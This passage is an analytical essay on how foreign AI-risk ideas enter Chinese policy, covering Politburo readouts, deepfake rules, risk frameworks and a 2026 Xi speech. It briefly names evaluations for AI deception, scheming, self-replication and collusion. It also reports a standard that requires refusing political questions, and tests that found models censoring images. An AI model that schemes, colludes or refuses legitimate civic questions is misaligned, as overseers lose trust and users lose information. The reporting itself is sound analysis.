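Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI were more cautious than Singer. They noted that the leadership had never before called AI risks "unprecedented", and that documents of this kind normally give safety a sentence or two, not a whole paragraph. But they found similar ideas about monitoring and emergencies in 2021 ethics guidelines and in the national emergency plan, which the government had revised two months earlier. The readout does not name specific dangers. They thought it plausible but unconfirmed that the session had covered the risks of the most advanced models, and judged that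 Xi had amplified China's existing policy without changing its direction.

Wagner and Zhou seem closest to the truth. Xi called both the opportunities and the risks "unprecedented" in the same sentence, so he may have chosen the word partly for balance. The call for monitoring and emergency response is better evidence of concern, because ministries can act on it. Toner's observation is compatible with this, since leaders can take AI risk more seriously without borrowing the vocabulary of Western AI companies. Her observation is more relevant to whether they had been reading Western essays on superintelligence, and it is slight evidence that they had not.

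Paul Triolo of the Asia Society saw a different foreign influence. He described a growing sense in Beijing that the United States intends to race to AGI and use it to gain a decisive advantage over China. Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* advocates something close to this, so if Triolo is right, the central idea of Western strategy writing has reached the leadership in some form. But the readout mentions neither AGI nor the United States, and American limits on chip sales alone could have given Chinese leaders the same impression.

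The choice of Zheng can also be read in opposite ways. Toner saw a scientist from an older field, while ChinaTalk's contributor saw someone alert to danger and compared Xi's chosen experts to Bengio and Hinton. Zheng has called AI a double-edged sword and noted that technology has caused disasters in the past. However, Tan used the same phrase in a 2018 lecture that dismissed fears of robot rule, so it is little evidence of concern about AI risk. For years Zheng also listed giving machines self-awareness and emotions among the field's three great challenges, as goals for researchers, a framing that Bengio and Hinton would be unlikely to use.

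### What the readouts leave out

A readout mostly records what Xi wants officials to do. Xinhua gives Zheng's lecture one sentence, saying that he explained the subject and made suggestions for work. The *People's Daily* list uses almost identical wording for nearly every other lecturer. The slides, background papers and members' discussion stay private. Outsiders' closest material to the lecture is a set of slides from Zheng's 2023 talk on machine behaviour and robotics.

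Tan's lecture gives some idea of how much readouts leave out. A readout in the usual form would have kept the lecture's call for sounder laws and more basic research but omitted its references to McKinsey, the Oxford report and *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*. An outsider who saw only the readout could easily have concluded that Tan had used no foreign sources.

Even a complete transcript would not show what the leaders had read. One Politburo member might know *AI 2027* from an internal report and never mention it at a session. Another might hear a lecturer cite it and soon forget the title. The readout would look the same in both cases, because Triolo is probably right that its main purpose is to signal Xi's preferences to industry and the bureaucracy. Even if a foreign essay had alarmed the whole Politburo, the only public sign might be another line about self-reliance in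 chips.

Some Politburo sessions have no readout. The *People's Daily* list goes from the 12th session, in February 2024, to the 14th, in May. CSIS has readouts for the 25th session, in April 2026, and the 27th, in July, but searches found no readout of a 26th. Either missing session could have been about AI, or about something the party considers more sensitive. Searches up to early December 2026 found no session later than the 27th. The Politburo may have held none since then, or may not have announced them.

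Other top bodies have also become less open. The Japan Times (2023) reported that the Politburo had published no statement in three separate months since October 2022, as many as it had missed in nearly five years of Xi's previous term. Trivium China (2025), a consultancy, found that a party commission on reform had met seven times since October 2022 but announced only six of the meetings. The count of AI sessions therefore includes only those the party chose to make public. It is probably close to the true number, since most sessions get a readout, but a secret session would be more likely than a public one to deal with foreign threats.

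### Meeting leaders in person

Some people can put foreign ideas to Chinese leaders without a report or a lecture on AI. Xue Lan has lectured at three Politburo study sessions, most recently in 2019 on emergency management, so he knows from experience what the leadership requires. Xi has written to Andrew Yao to praise him, but the letter is weak evidence that Xi shares Yao's worries about AI, because Yao is also famous in China for training computer scientists. Xue and Yao both take part in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring Chinese and Western scientists together, and either could informally mention something from those meetings to an official.

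Foreign executives also meet senior leaders. On 13 October 2026 Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, who sits on the Politburo's seven-man Standing Committee, met members of the advisory board of Tsinghua's business school in Beijing, including its chair, Tim Cook, long the chief executive of Apple. Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier discusses AI with Tsinghua SEM advisory board members* (2026) reports that the discussion focused on the development and governance of AI. Ding also heads the party's Central Science and Technology Commission, so few people in China are better placed to act on what he hears.

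Xinhua reported more of Ding's message than of his visitors'. He asked them to support the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, a body China is promoting. They praised China's achievements in AI and said they would stay committed to the Chinese market. The executives may well have raised concerns that Xinhua left out, and a vice premier could learn more from them about where American AI is heading than from most translated essays. But they want to keep doing business in China, so they are unlikely to bring up how AI might help the party stay in power.

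## What imported ideas have changed in Chinese AI policy

Regulations are easier for outsiders to study than private conversations with leaders, because the government publishes them and researchers can look for who first used their terms. The best-documented case is China's 2022 rules on AI-generated media. Early Chinese discussion of the problem relied heavily on American sources, but much less of the final text came from abroad.

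### The policy funnel

The usual model of how China makes AI rules is the "policy funnel", described in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023). An issue enters the funnel because of a real-world event, such as a scandal or the release of a popular new app. Officials judge it in light of party ideology and Xi's priorities. Academics, journalists, think tanks and companies then debate what to do, in what Sheehan calls the "world of ideas", and finally ministries and party bodies write the rule. In practice, issues move back and forth between these stages. Xi sets the general direction but does not seem to help draft particular AI rules.

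Foreign writing mostly reaches Chinese AI policy through scholars and other outside experts. Sheehan (2024) reports in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* that the internet regulator may consult more than a hundred outside experts on a single regulation and asks some of them to draft passages. Any of them can bring an example from abroad. Chinese policymaking has long drawn on foreign ideas in this way. In earlier decades, Eastern European economists and Japanese industrial planners influenced leading Chinese scholars.

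Sheehan works backwards from a finished regulation. He breaks it into its terms, concepts and requirements, looks for early uses of each in state media, scholarship and company reports, and talks to people who advised the drafters. The method works best with unusual words. "Algorithmic recommendation" rarely appeared in state media until late 2016, so its sudden spread during a campaign against one news app is a good clue to the origin of the 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms. A common word like "safety" gives no such clue. Because the method starts from the finished regulation, it will also miss any foreign proposal that Chinese drafters read and rejected.

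### From "deepfake" to "deep synthesis"

The Cyberspace Administration worried about how new technology affected online content before it paid attention to deepfakes. Toutiao, a news app from the company that later created TikTok, used algorithms to choose stories to suit each reader. In December 2016 its founder rejected the idea that it needed an editor-in-chief, and the *People's Daily* replied that an age of algorithms needed editors even more. In April 2018 the regulator made app stores block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks. The party wanted to be able to hold a person responsible for what the public read, and nothing in Sheehan's account suggests that it got this idea from foreigners.

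The word "deepfake" began as the username of someone on the American site Reddit who, in late 2017, put the faces of female celebrities into pornographic films. The first Chinese state media article to mention deepfakes, in August 2018, was about an American military research project to detect them. In February 2019 a Chinese user called "Face Change Bro" put the actress Yang Mi's face on another actress in a clip from a 1994 television drama, and the video spread quickly. Chinese journalists turned to New York University research, American think tanks and a fake video of Barack Obama that BuzzFeed had helped to make. Almost every early state media article on deepfakes cited American research.

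Two months after the video, a subcommittee of the legislature announced amendments against using information technology to fake a person's likeness. The regulator had already asked an industry alliance to set up a committee, led by CAICT, to study deepfakes and recommendation algorithms. In August 2019 a face-swapping app called Zao topped Apple's Chinese download chart within days of its release. That November the regulator banned the use of deep learning to spread fake news and required labels on fabricated audio and video. In December 2020 the party's Central Committee included deepfakes in a long list of problems that needed new laws.

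Tencent, which owns WeChat, had meanwhile been trying to replace the term "deepfake". Its large film, streaming and games businesses could use AI-generated media, so it had reason to fear strict rules. In a May 2020 report, its research institute called "deepfake" an "amateur and unscientific" name for all such content and proposed "deep synthesis" (深度合成) instead. The institute covered American and European bills on deepfakes at some length, but urged governments not to rush. State media had never used "deep synthesis" before the report, but in January 2022 the term appeared in the title of the regulator's draft. Sheehan could not establish whether Tencent had lobbied for it or officials had simply picked it up.

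The change may have worked against Tencent. To show how useful the technology could be, its report discussed many kinds of AI-generated media other than deepfakes, and the regulator then wrote rules that covered them too. The final version, signed on 25 November 2022, applies to text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes. Providers must put a digital watermark in all generated content and add a visible label where it might mislead the public. They must check users' requests and the system's output, and remind users to get consent before editing someone's biometric features, such as a face. They must also keep to the "correct political direction", and tools that could affect national security or "the nation's image" need a security assessment.

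Foreign sources therefore supplied the original name of the problem, many of the examples and some of the technical research. The political requirements clearly came from the party, and the consent rule fits the Chinese debate about likeness rights that Face Change Bro set off. It is harder to tell where the labelling rule came from, since anyone worried about convincing fakes could think of labelling them.

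The rules on recommendation algorithms and deep synthesis also created an algorithm registry, where companies file information about algorithms that can influence public opinion. One expert the regulator consulted had pointed to New York City's new directory of the algorithms that city agencies use, and the public parts of the two look similar. But China already had registries for many other things, including blockchains, and the legal scholar Liu Deliang had called for an algorithm registry in 2016. New York's directory was probably a supporting example. If the drafters did borrow from it, they changed its purpose from helping citizens check on their government to helping the government check on companies.

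Foreign research can also influence Chinese policy indirectly, without officials knowing the source. The rules on recommendation algorithms protect delivery workers whose schedules are set by software, and advisers on the drafting told Sheehan that a 2020 exposé in a Chinese magazine was the reason. The exposé drew on Chinese sociologists, who often cited American academics such as Nick Seaver.

### "Public good"

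A regulator wrote the deep synthesis rules, but foreign wording may also reach Xi. Two phrases in Xinhua's readout of the April 2025 Politburo session on AI are possible examples. In one, as translated, Xi says that AI can be an "international public good that enriches all of humanity". Economists use "public good" for something like clean air, which one person can enjoy without leaving less for anyone else.

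Scott Singer wrote in DigiChina's *Xi's Message to the Politburo on AI* that Xi's term came directly from international statements such as the one the International Dialogues on AI Safety issued in Venice in 2024. According to Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, the scientists in Venice warned that loss of human control or malicious use of AI could be catastrophic for everyone. They argued that governments should recognise AI safety as a "global public good" because the risks are global.

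ChinaTalk's anonymous contributor thinks it plausible that this language influenced Xi, but noticed two changes. Xi said "international" (国际) where the scientists had said "global" (全球). Xinhua's English report lost this difference by translating both as "global". Xi was also talking about the benefits of AI rather than its safety, in a passage about helping developing countries. The scientists argued that preventing a catastrophe helps every country, so countries should share the work. Xi's statement was closer to an offer of Chinese technology, which someone could accept even if they thought AI was perfectly safe.

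The Venice statement was also partly Chinese. Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang were two of the four scientists who convened the meeting. Xue Lan, who also took part, had led the drafting of the Chinese report that used the idea two months earlier. Chinese diplomats had spent years describing the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas infrastructure programme, as an international public good, and Xi's sentence sounds more like the diplomats than the scientists. The Venice statement may have made the phrase seem natural for AI, but Xi's speechwriters could have taken it from Chinese diplomacy.

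A participant quoted in *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), an announcement of the Venice statement, said that many governments, including China's, had used the results of the dialogues behind the statement in making policy. That could well be true of some Chinese documents, but people who write such statements would like to believe that governments use them.

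The shift from safety to benefits has lasted in later official usage, which supports ChinaTalk's reading. In July 2026 Xi said that China was committed to providing "international public goods relating to AI", and most of his examples were training and technical help for other countries. But the word "global" came back the same month, when China's planning agency promised "global public scientific goods" to developing countries, so the choice of adjective may matter less than ChinaTalk's contributor thought.

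### "Early warning" and "emergency response"

The readout also includes a call for systems of technology monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response. ChinaTalk's contributor thought this resembled the "early warning thresholds" in the documents that the China AI Safety and Development Association had handed out in Paris two months earlier. Western AI companies had already published frameworks with such thresholds. If the resemblance is not a coincidence, the idea went from those companies to Chinese safety specialists and then to Xi.

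However, China had used similar language for years, including in the 2021 ethics guidelines that Wagner and Zhou cited in DigiChina's forum. Xi also asks for much the same measures for floods and earthquakes. At the April 2026 Politburo session on natural disasters, he called for stronger monitoring and early warning and better emergency plans (CSIS translation).

The wording therefore most likely originated in China. The thresholds, the one distinctive part of the Paris documents, appear in neither Xi's remarks nor the association's own Chinese text. That text may have borrowed from Chinese emergency management, a subject on which Xue Lan once lectured the Politburo. Foreign research could still have helped persuade officials that AI is a danger that needs an alarm system, as floods and epidemics do, but comparing phrases cannot show whether it did.

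Part of the formula has since entered the law. The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, includes its first article on AI safety and development. The article supports basic AI research and calls for better ethical rules and stronger risk monitoring and assessment, according to Zhang Linghan in *构建多方协同治理格局 合力共筑网络安全屏障*.

### Western risks on Chinese lists

Lists of risks are more useful to compare than single phrases, because a whole set of items is unlikely to match by accident. The main official list is the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which two bodies under the Cyberspace Administration released in September 2025. Companies do not have to follow it, but version 1.0 led to a draft plan for technical standards within four months. Ten days after version 2.0 came out, one of the two bodies invited organisations to help write a standard for grading risks.

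The framework covers nearly thirty risks. *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, from SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, explains that they fall into three classes: flaws inherent in the technology, dangers from how people use it, and "derivative" effects on society and the environment. The last class is new and includes job losses, energy use and harm to education. The framework also has five levels of severity, the highest being "extremely serious".

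Many of the additions would be familiar to a Western reader. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, describe warnings that terrorists could learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons from AI systems, and that criminals could turn openly released models into malicious ones. The drafters suggest keeping sensitive material out of the training data to reduce the weapons risk. To guard against loss of control, they also propose circuit breakers and one-click controls for extreme situations. The party's usual concern with politically sensitive content remains, and Sheehan and Singer expect it to stay the main reason for binding rules.

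People close to the framework are fairly open about its connection to foreign ideas. Hong Yanqing, a law and cybersecurity specialist at the Beijing Institute of Technology, told China Daily that the update brought China further into line with international norms and responded to shared concepts such as "trustworthy AI". An official from the national computer emergency centre, which co-published the framework, also said that it was in line with global trends, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. China Daily writes for foreigners, so Hong's remarks there may have been tailored to them, but he made much the same point to Chinese readers in a commentary quoted by Sheehan and Singer, which said that the update had brought existential risks from AI into policy considerations.

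Sheehan and Singer think the framework is mainly for domestic use, and the timing supports their view. The regulator released it during a Chinese cybersecurity week, although diplomats could have presented it at the United Nations a week later. If Sheehan and Singer are right, the imported categories will probably have practical effects, because Chinese standards bodies and companies will have to work with them.

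The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published in 2025, is even closer to Western practice. It sets thresholds called "red lines," which mark unacceptable outcomes, and "yellow lines," which are early signs that a model may be approaching one. The laboratory has used the framework to test models for seven risks, most of which also worry safety teams at Western companies: cyberattacks, biological and chemical dangers, persuasion and manipulation, deception and scheming, AI research without human control, self-replication, and collusion between AI systems.

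Neither framework seems to treat the seizure or concentration of political power as a separate risk. None of the laboratory's seven tests covers it, although mass persuasion comes close. Sheehan and Singer mention no such category in the official framework, but this is only moderately good evidence, because the framework lists nearly thirty risks and they may not have reported them all.

Chinese drafters could have left the subject out simply by copying the standard Western list, rather than because of censorship, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* has the same gap. The official framework does include a principle that humans should keep the final decision, but it apparently does not specify which humans. Sheehan and Singer suggest that, for the party, an AI that escapes human control also escapes the party's control.

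A web search found no version 3.0 of the official framework in 2026. Newer Chinese work has concentrated on AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. In July 2026 the standards authority approved work on a mandatory national standard for agent safety, according to the industry bulletin *网信产业动态周报* (2026). The bulletin also quotes the planning agency's spokesman, Jiang Yi, promising to speed up a national AI law and offer a governance approach with "Chinese characteristics". The law's drafters are unlikely to publicise any ideas they take from abroad.

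### Xi's speech of July 2026

Xi's speech at the opening of the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026 is the clearest statement of the current official position on AI risk. The government published the full text, which it had not done for his remarks at the two Politburo sessions on AI. In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, Xi (2026) repeats the call for monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and says that AI must always remain under human control. Near the end, he asks for measures "to forestall loss of control" to be constantly improved.

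Much of the speech is about other things. Xi supports open-source AI, offers developing countries 5,000 places on AI courses over five years, and objects to countries that stretch national security too far, presumably a reference to American limits on chip sales. Still, the passage on risk is unusually prominent. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group observes in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* that safety used to come near the end of leaders' remarks, often mentioned briefly alongside other topics.

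Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies writes in the same collection that this was Xi's first known mention of losing control of AI specifically. He had raised the danger in January, at the Politburo session where the head of CAICT lectured, but he was speaking of future technologies in general.

"Loss of control" (失控) is a better candidate for an imported idea than either phrase from 2025. The word is ordinary Chinese, but Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) found that Chinese writers had no established definition of it for AI and had to work one out from the general meaning of "control". Leaders had long asked for AI to be "controllable", but Sheehan's Carnegie Endowment article on AI safety points out that the context suggested they meant national security and China's own command of the technology. Western researchers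 had already been writing for decades about machines that escape human control. Some Chinese scientists had also written about this, including Gao Wen in 2021, so Xi's advisers could have got the idea from either group.

Even in this case, the meaning of the imported idea may have changed. Arcesati doubts that Chinese leaders are worried about alignment in the Western sense, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend. The day before the speech, the party's main theory journal published an essay that, on her reading, broadens human control to include preserving people's own judgement and power in an age of AI. An official who has read that essay might think "loss of control" includes people relying on chatbots to think for them.

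Arcesati also sees a possible hint of concern about flaws in the models themselves in Xi's reference to "inherent and secondary" risks (内生和衍生风险). A simpler explanation is that the speechwriters had read Framework 2.0. English versions of the framework use "derivative" for the Chinese word translated here as "secondary", and "inherent" is the name of the framework's first class of risks. If so, Xi took the vocabulary from a Chinese standards committee, whose list of risks drew substantially on foreign work. After an idea has passed through a committee and a speechwriter, its wording is unlikely to show where it came from.

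The experts disagree about why Xi now talks about these risks more. Lu thinks China's leaders could ignore the dangers of the most advanced models while Chinese companies were well behind, and now want to look like responsible leaders of the field. Lu leaves open whether this is strategy or opportunism. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China expects more testing before companies release models and stricter rules on what they can release. If that happens, it will be better evidence of concern than the speech, since testing costs money and slows down Chinese companies.

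### Borrowing and parallel invention

Foreign ideas have been most useful to Chinese regulators as existing material they can work from. CAICT's 2024 report on AI risk governance, *人工智能风险治理报告*, says it draws widely on international initiatives, other countries' efforts and industry practice to produce a framework for Chinese companies. A regulator who needs rules quickly can save months by starting from someone else's list of risks, whatever they think of the arguments behind it.

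In industrial policy the leadership seems to respond more to what foreigners do than to what they write. In DigiChina's collection on the Politburo session, Paul Triolo read Xi's 2025 call for home-grown chips and software as a direct answer to American policy. Chinese policy has still adopted some foreign terms. Johanna Costigan, in the same collection, noticed that Xi wanted AI to bring about a "paradigm shift" in science, an expression that foreign AI researchers have long used about their own work. In Chinese documents it now also covers the upgrading of traditional industries and changes in administrative law.

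Diplomats have the most freedom to change the meaning of imported ideas, because they mainly need words that other governments will accept. "Public good" is the clearest example. During the Shanghai conference, the Cyberspace Administration also issued an initiative on governing AI agents, with a section on respecting different models of governance. Few foreign safety researchers would object to international rules for agents, but that section makes it easier for Beijing to reject foreign criticism of how it uses agents.

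A sceptic could argue that China would have developed any one of these ideas without foreign influence. Kevin Neville, another DigiChina contributor, argues that Chinese AI policy is best understood as part of a worldwide pattern, since governments everywhere face similar economic and technological pressures. The objection is strong for deepfake labels and early warning systems. It is weaker for the seven risks that Shanghai AI Laboratory tests, because two groups working separately would be unlikely to choose the same specific list. It hardly applies to "deep synthesis", an unusual term with a known first user, but that term came from a company in Shenzhen rather than from abroad.

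Sheehan's interviews are more convincing than any comparison of texts. Without them, nobody outside the drafting process would know that an expert had brought up New York's directory, and the influence of the magazine exposé would be only a plausible guess. No comparable interviews seem to be public for Framework 2.0 or Xi's speech.

International meetings make it even harder to tell which ideas are imported. In April 2026, Yao, Zhang, Yoshua Bengio and other scientists met in London for the fifth of the dialogues on AI safety. According to Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research (2026), they warned in a joint statement that groups with little technical skill might have some of a state's cyberattack abilities within a year. If that warning later appears in a Chinese regulation, it will be hard to call it a foreign idea, because Chinese scientists helped write it.

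## How Chinese institutions treat writing on AI and authoritarian rule

Chinese officials can adopt a foreign idea about testing AI models without conceding anything about how China is governed. Doing the same with Western work on how AI helps autocrats keep power is much harder, because China is usually its main example. There is almost no public Chinese discussion of AI-enabled lock-in, so the best guide is how Chinese writers have received the older and larger body of work on "digital authoritarianism" (数字威权主义), the use of digital technology to watch, censor and manipulate a population.

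Feldstein's *How Artificial Intelligence Is Reshaping Repression* (2019) is one of the better-known arguments that AI lets a government repress people with far fewer police and soldiers. Davidson and colleagues later took this idea much further in their report on coups. Writers on digital authoritarianism mostly describe existing systems and seldom ask whether a regime could last for centuries.

### A reply from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences

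One of the most direct Chinese replies is Qiu Jing's *数字时代中美价值观竞争透视* (2023), an article on competition between Chinese and American values in the digital age. Qiu is an editor at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), a large state research body, and published it in a Peking University journal.

Qiu first disputes the charge, noting that Chinese cities use smart cameras to spot illegal street stalls and litter, and that public bodies used big data to trace infections during the pandemic. Qiu says residents support such uses because they improve daily life, and that Chinese law limits what state bodies may do with personal information. Qiu then makes the same charge against the United States, citing the PRISM surveillance programme, a 2008 law on monitoring calls and emails, and facial recognition at the Mexican border. Qiu adds that Washington objected little when India cut off the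 internet in Kashmir for 550 days.

Qiu ends by recommending that China develop a theory in which effective government is enough to make a political system acceptable, publicise what digital technology has done for Chinese citizens, and expose American surveillance. Qiu also recommends more detailed data protection laws, including better rules on the government's own use of data, which would restrain the state a little. None of the advice is about making surveillance work better.

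Qiu's footnotes, which include a US Senate report, a House hearing, think-tank papers and several academic articles, give some idea of what a Chinese scholar finds when researching this subject. Qiu twice reports Nicholas Wright's argument in *Foreign Affairs* that AI could strengthen authoritarian states' control of society. Qiu uses it to explain why Americans are anxious about China and does not say whether Wright is correct. A paper by Tiberiu Dragu and Yonatan Lupu is closer to lock-in analysis. In their formal model, better technology makes autocrats more likely to stop their opponents from organising. Qiu mentions the paper only as an example of the critical articles that Western journals publish.

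The oddest citation is to Yuval Noah Harari's essay "Why Technology Favors Tyranny", which warns that AI could remove many of democracy's practical advantages over dictatorship. Qiu cites it instead for the claim that very rich people can manipulate voters until elections offer only the appearance of democracy. Qiu may not have read all these works closely, but had clearly found the relevant literature, so a lack of translations does not explain why the article avoids its main question.

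Qiu openly describes the harm the label has done: British cities dropped smart-city contracts with Chinese companies, Huawei lost market share in Europe and the United States, and China entered negotiations on digital rules at a moral disadvantage. These losses give Chinese institutes commercial and diplomatic reasons to follow Western work on AI and repression, even if they have no interest in its theory.

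Qiu bases part of the American case on a 2022 article in the journal *American Studies* (美国研究) by Liu Guozhu of Zhejiang University. The article's title puts "digital authoritarianism" in quotation marks and links the idea to great-power competition. The more practical *塑造大国竞争的工具* (Yin Nannan and Liu Guozhu, 2021) examines the Biden administration's plans for a technology alliance meant to be held together by shared democratic values and economic interests. Yin and Liu look for weak points in the plans, such as disputes over who would set the agenda, the difficulty of keeping a broad alliance effective, and doubts about whether American policy would last. They treat talk of democratic values as part of a rival's strategy, which is probably how an official planning a response would want to see it.

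### Answering with "digital hegemony"

Many Chinese writers make a countercharge instead of a rebuttal, and their usual term is "digital hegemony" (数字霸权). *Digital Hegemony*, Chen's entry in China Media Project's dictionary of party language, describes the term as one used since early in the Xi era to criticise American dominance of digital technology.

Hu Ying, a professor at Sun Yat-sen University, develops the charge in Marxist terms in *数字帝国主义视阈下美国的数字霸权批判* (2024). Hu argues that American technology giants extract other countries' data and control the routes into digital space, and that Washington uses this position to entrench its cultural and political dominance. *人工智能时代数字殖民主义的生成原因与中国应对* (2025), by Chen Jian, who teaches at Donghua University in Shanghai, opens with Xi's remark about AI as an international public good. Chen argues that AI will benefit humanity if China promotes it and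 could be disastrous if Western capitalist powers do.

The countercharge has also appeared in *Qiushi* (求是), the party's main theory journal. Tracking People's Daily's *Cai Cuihong on the Nature & Harms of America's Digital Hegemony* summarises an article there by Cai, a specialist on the United States at Fudan University, who argues that American companies' dominance at every level of technology harms countries around the world. According to the newsletter, *Qiushi* is mainly for Chinese officials and policy specialists, so at least some of this writing is more than propaganda for foreigners.

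These articles resemble lock-in analysis more than they first appear to. Hu describes a small group of powerful actors, American companies and the state behind them, who use their control of data and infrastructure to keep everyone else dependent. Western writers fear something similar from a government equipped with AI.

In 2026 a Jishou University journal published a Chinese translation of an essay on AI by Federico Cugurullo, a geographer at Trinity College Dublin. Cugurullo argues that the problem is a few powerful interests controlling AI and making decisions undemocratically, rather than AI escaping human control. He wants citizens to be able to steer the development of AI or stop it. The essay calls itself a Marxist critique, and its translator was a doctoral student at a school of Marxism, which presumably made it easier to publish. Amodei's American example of AI surveillance similarly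 survived translation.

Chinese scholars also have reasons to avoid Western terms. In *帝国主义与数字帝国主义的意识形态分析* (2022), Li Jiangjing of Tsinghua University warns that misunderstanding concepts can lead Chinese readers into "discourse traps", and treats avoiding these traps as part of ideological security. Li is writing about Western theories of imperialism, but the warning would apply at least as well to "authoritarian lock-in", so a Chinese academic who used that phrase as a neutral technical term would be taking a risk.

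### Political security as a research subject

Party schools are very interested in threats to the party's rule, though none of these authors works at one. CSIS's *Ideological Security in the Framework of the Overall National Security Outlook* is a translation of a long article by a researcher at the Central Party School, which trains senior officials. The researcher argues that Western countries export ideas like freedom and democracy to China in order to overthrow the party and the socialist system. On this view, a foreign article about how one-party states survive or fall may be part of that effort.

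Concern with political security, a term whose meaning changed in Tan's lecture to the legislature, creates a steady demand for research on such threats. Some of this demand is visible in grants. The National Social Science Fund paid for Cai Cuihong and Li Yuhua's *全球数字治理赤字* (2024), an article on failures of global digital governance, through a key project on digital sovereignty. The project's title places digital sovereignty within Xi's holistic view of national security. A national programme for high-end think tanks funded Yin and Liu. Such grants, like leaders' written comments, reward scholars for presenting foreign work as relevant to the party's security.

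China's security officials have publicly applied the idea to AI at least three times. In November 2023 the Ministry of State Security published an article on AI and national security. *National Security Challenges Raised by Artificial Intelligence* (Akin Gump, 2023), a law firm's summary, lists data theft, cyberattacks, and economic and military risks. *Polluted data poses risk to AI safety, ministry says* (Zou, 2025) reports that in August 2025 the ministry warned that training data often contains false information, fabricated narratives and biased viewpoints. A foreign intelligence service could plant such material, but so could anyone who posts online, and "biased" can cover much ordinary political opinion.

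The third warning, in June 2026, was about access to models. Services known as "AI transfer stations" resell access to Chinese and overseas models in bulk, and the ministry said some were unlicensed, poorly protected and prone to leaking or reselling users' data (Ministry of State Security's *AI Transfer Stations*, translated for the newsletter Sinocism). MLex interpreted this as a sign that Beijing was extending its attention from AI developers to the companies that connect them to users (*China turns AI scrutiny to gateways connecting users to models*, 2026). The warning focuses on data, but controlling the resellers would also make it harder for Chinese users to reach models that do not follow party rules on content, though that may not have been the purpose.

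All three were public articles, two of them on the ministry's WeChat account, so they show what the ministry wants citizens and companies to worry about. Its internal analysis could be quite different.

Academics have been more willing to discuss politics directly. In an article on ChatGPT, which Arcesati and Creemers examine in *Chinese Assessments of AI*, Huang Rihan and Yao Haolong worried that Western countries would use such tools to manipulate public opinion and wage "cognitive warfare" against China. They also expected leadership in AI to help the United States keep its global dominance. They suggested that China set up regional organisations to share models, training data and technology with other countries.

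Dependence on foreign models is a common complaint. Mo Hongwei (2024) of Harbin Engineering University describes language models as a challenge to data security, cultural security and social stability in *大语言模型对国家安全的挑战与应对*, and concludes that China needs an AI industry under its own control. But some party officials worry about Chinese models too. Jiang Guangxue and Zheng Fangyuan (2026) describe students who confide in chatbots and treat them as life mentors in *基于AI"情绪价值"功能风险审视的高校网络思政治理*. Both hold party or administrative posts at Peking University, and their main example is DeepSeek. They object that the models learn from huge amounts of unverified internet data, and want universities to build and control their own specialised models.

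Others see political danger in the technology's form. *文生视频模型的意识形态风险及其防范化解之策*, an article in a South China Normal University journal, identifies risks that text-to-video models pose to political direction, values and the guidance of public opinion. Yang Xiaotong (2025), a researcher at Zhejiang University, argues in *生成式人工智能的意识形态隐喻及其具象化风险应对* that even the design of a chatbot's interface can carry ideology.

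Nearly all of this work describes AI as something that could weaken the party's hold on society. Chinese authors rarely discuss in public how AI could strengthen that hold, at least in those words. They write about the cameras, databases and prediction software that could do so as "public management" or "social governance", and present them as services to citizens. A search of Chinese journals for work on AI and regime durability could easily miss the most relevant articles, because they are filed under traffic, policing or city administration.

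### Political control as a safety requirement

The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, which runs The Strategist, has published the most detailed case that official AI safety is partly political control. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025) relies heavily on a 2025 national standard for generative AI services. The standard requires developers to reject any source of training data in which more than 5 per cent of the material is "illegal or undesirable", and to test their models with at least 2,000 questions covering 31 categories of risk. A model should refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it is supposed to refuse, including those that incite subversion or breach "core socialist values".

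A test set for AI models from a Fudan University laboratory and a state electronics standards institute classifies questions about how to plan a peaceful demonstration, or how citizens can legally criticise government policy, as violations of socialist values. A model that passed such a test would probably refuse to discuss much of the literature on digital authoritarianism.

Ryan and colleagues also tested how models describe about 200 images, many of them politically sensitive, such as photographs of Tiananmen Square in 1989 and the 2019 Hong Kong protests. The Chinese models refused to answer or left out sensitive details more often than the American ones. Alibaba's Qwen3 VL showed the strongest signs of censorship, and its answers about Tiananmen changed more than most when the question was in Chinese. ChatGPT also toned down some of its answers, while Google's Gemini was the most open.

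This is strong evidence that official AI safety includes political control. Ryan and colleagues go further and say that ideological conformity is at the core of China's definition of AI safety. But the standard itself covers more than ideology. In the 2024 version of the requirements, from the national cybersecurity standards committee TC260, eight of the 31 categories come under core socialist values, and even these include terrorism, violence and obscenity. Nine more concern discrimination, and others cover privacy, trade secrets and accuracy. The 2025 standard also limits excessive caution by allowing a model to refuse no more than 5 per cent of the questions it is supposed to answer.

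The standard covers services that produce text and images for the public, so it concentrates on their output. Other Chinese safety work has different concerns. CAICT's 2026 report treats AI safety as a technical and industrial problem that is harder to test for than ordinary network security. CISS included a paper on terrorists' use of advanced language models in its collection on misuse. Framework 2.0 also goes well beyond censorship. Political control probably dominates the rules for chatbots, but it does not dominate everything that Chinese officials call AI safety.

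The Human Rights Foundation, which campaigns against authoritarian governments, paid for the Australian report. This may explain some of the report's stronger language. The funding matters less for the report's account of the standard's clauses, which other researchers can check.

### The authoritarian data problem

Some Western work describes where AI-based repression fails. An author might reasonably worry that publishing such an analysis would help officials repair the system.

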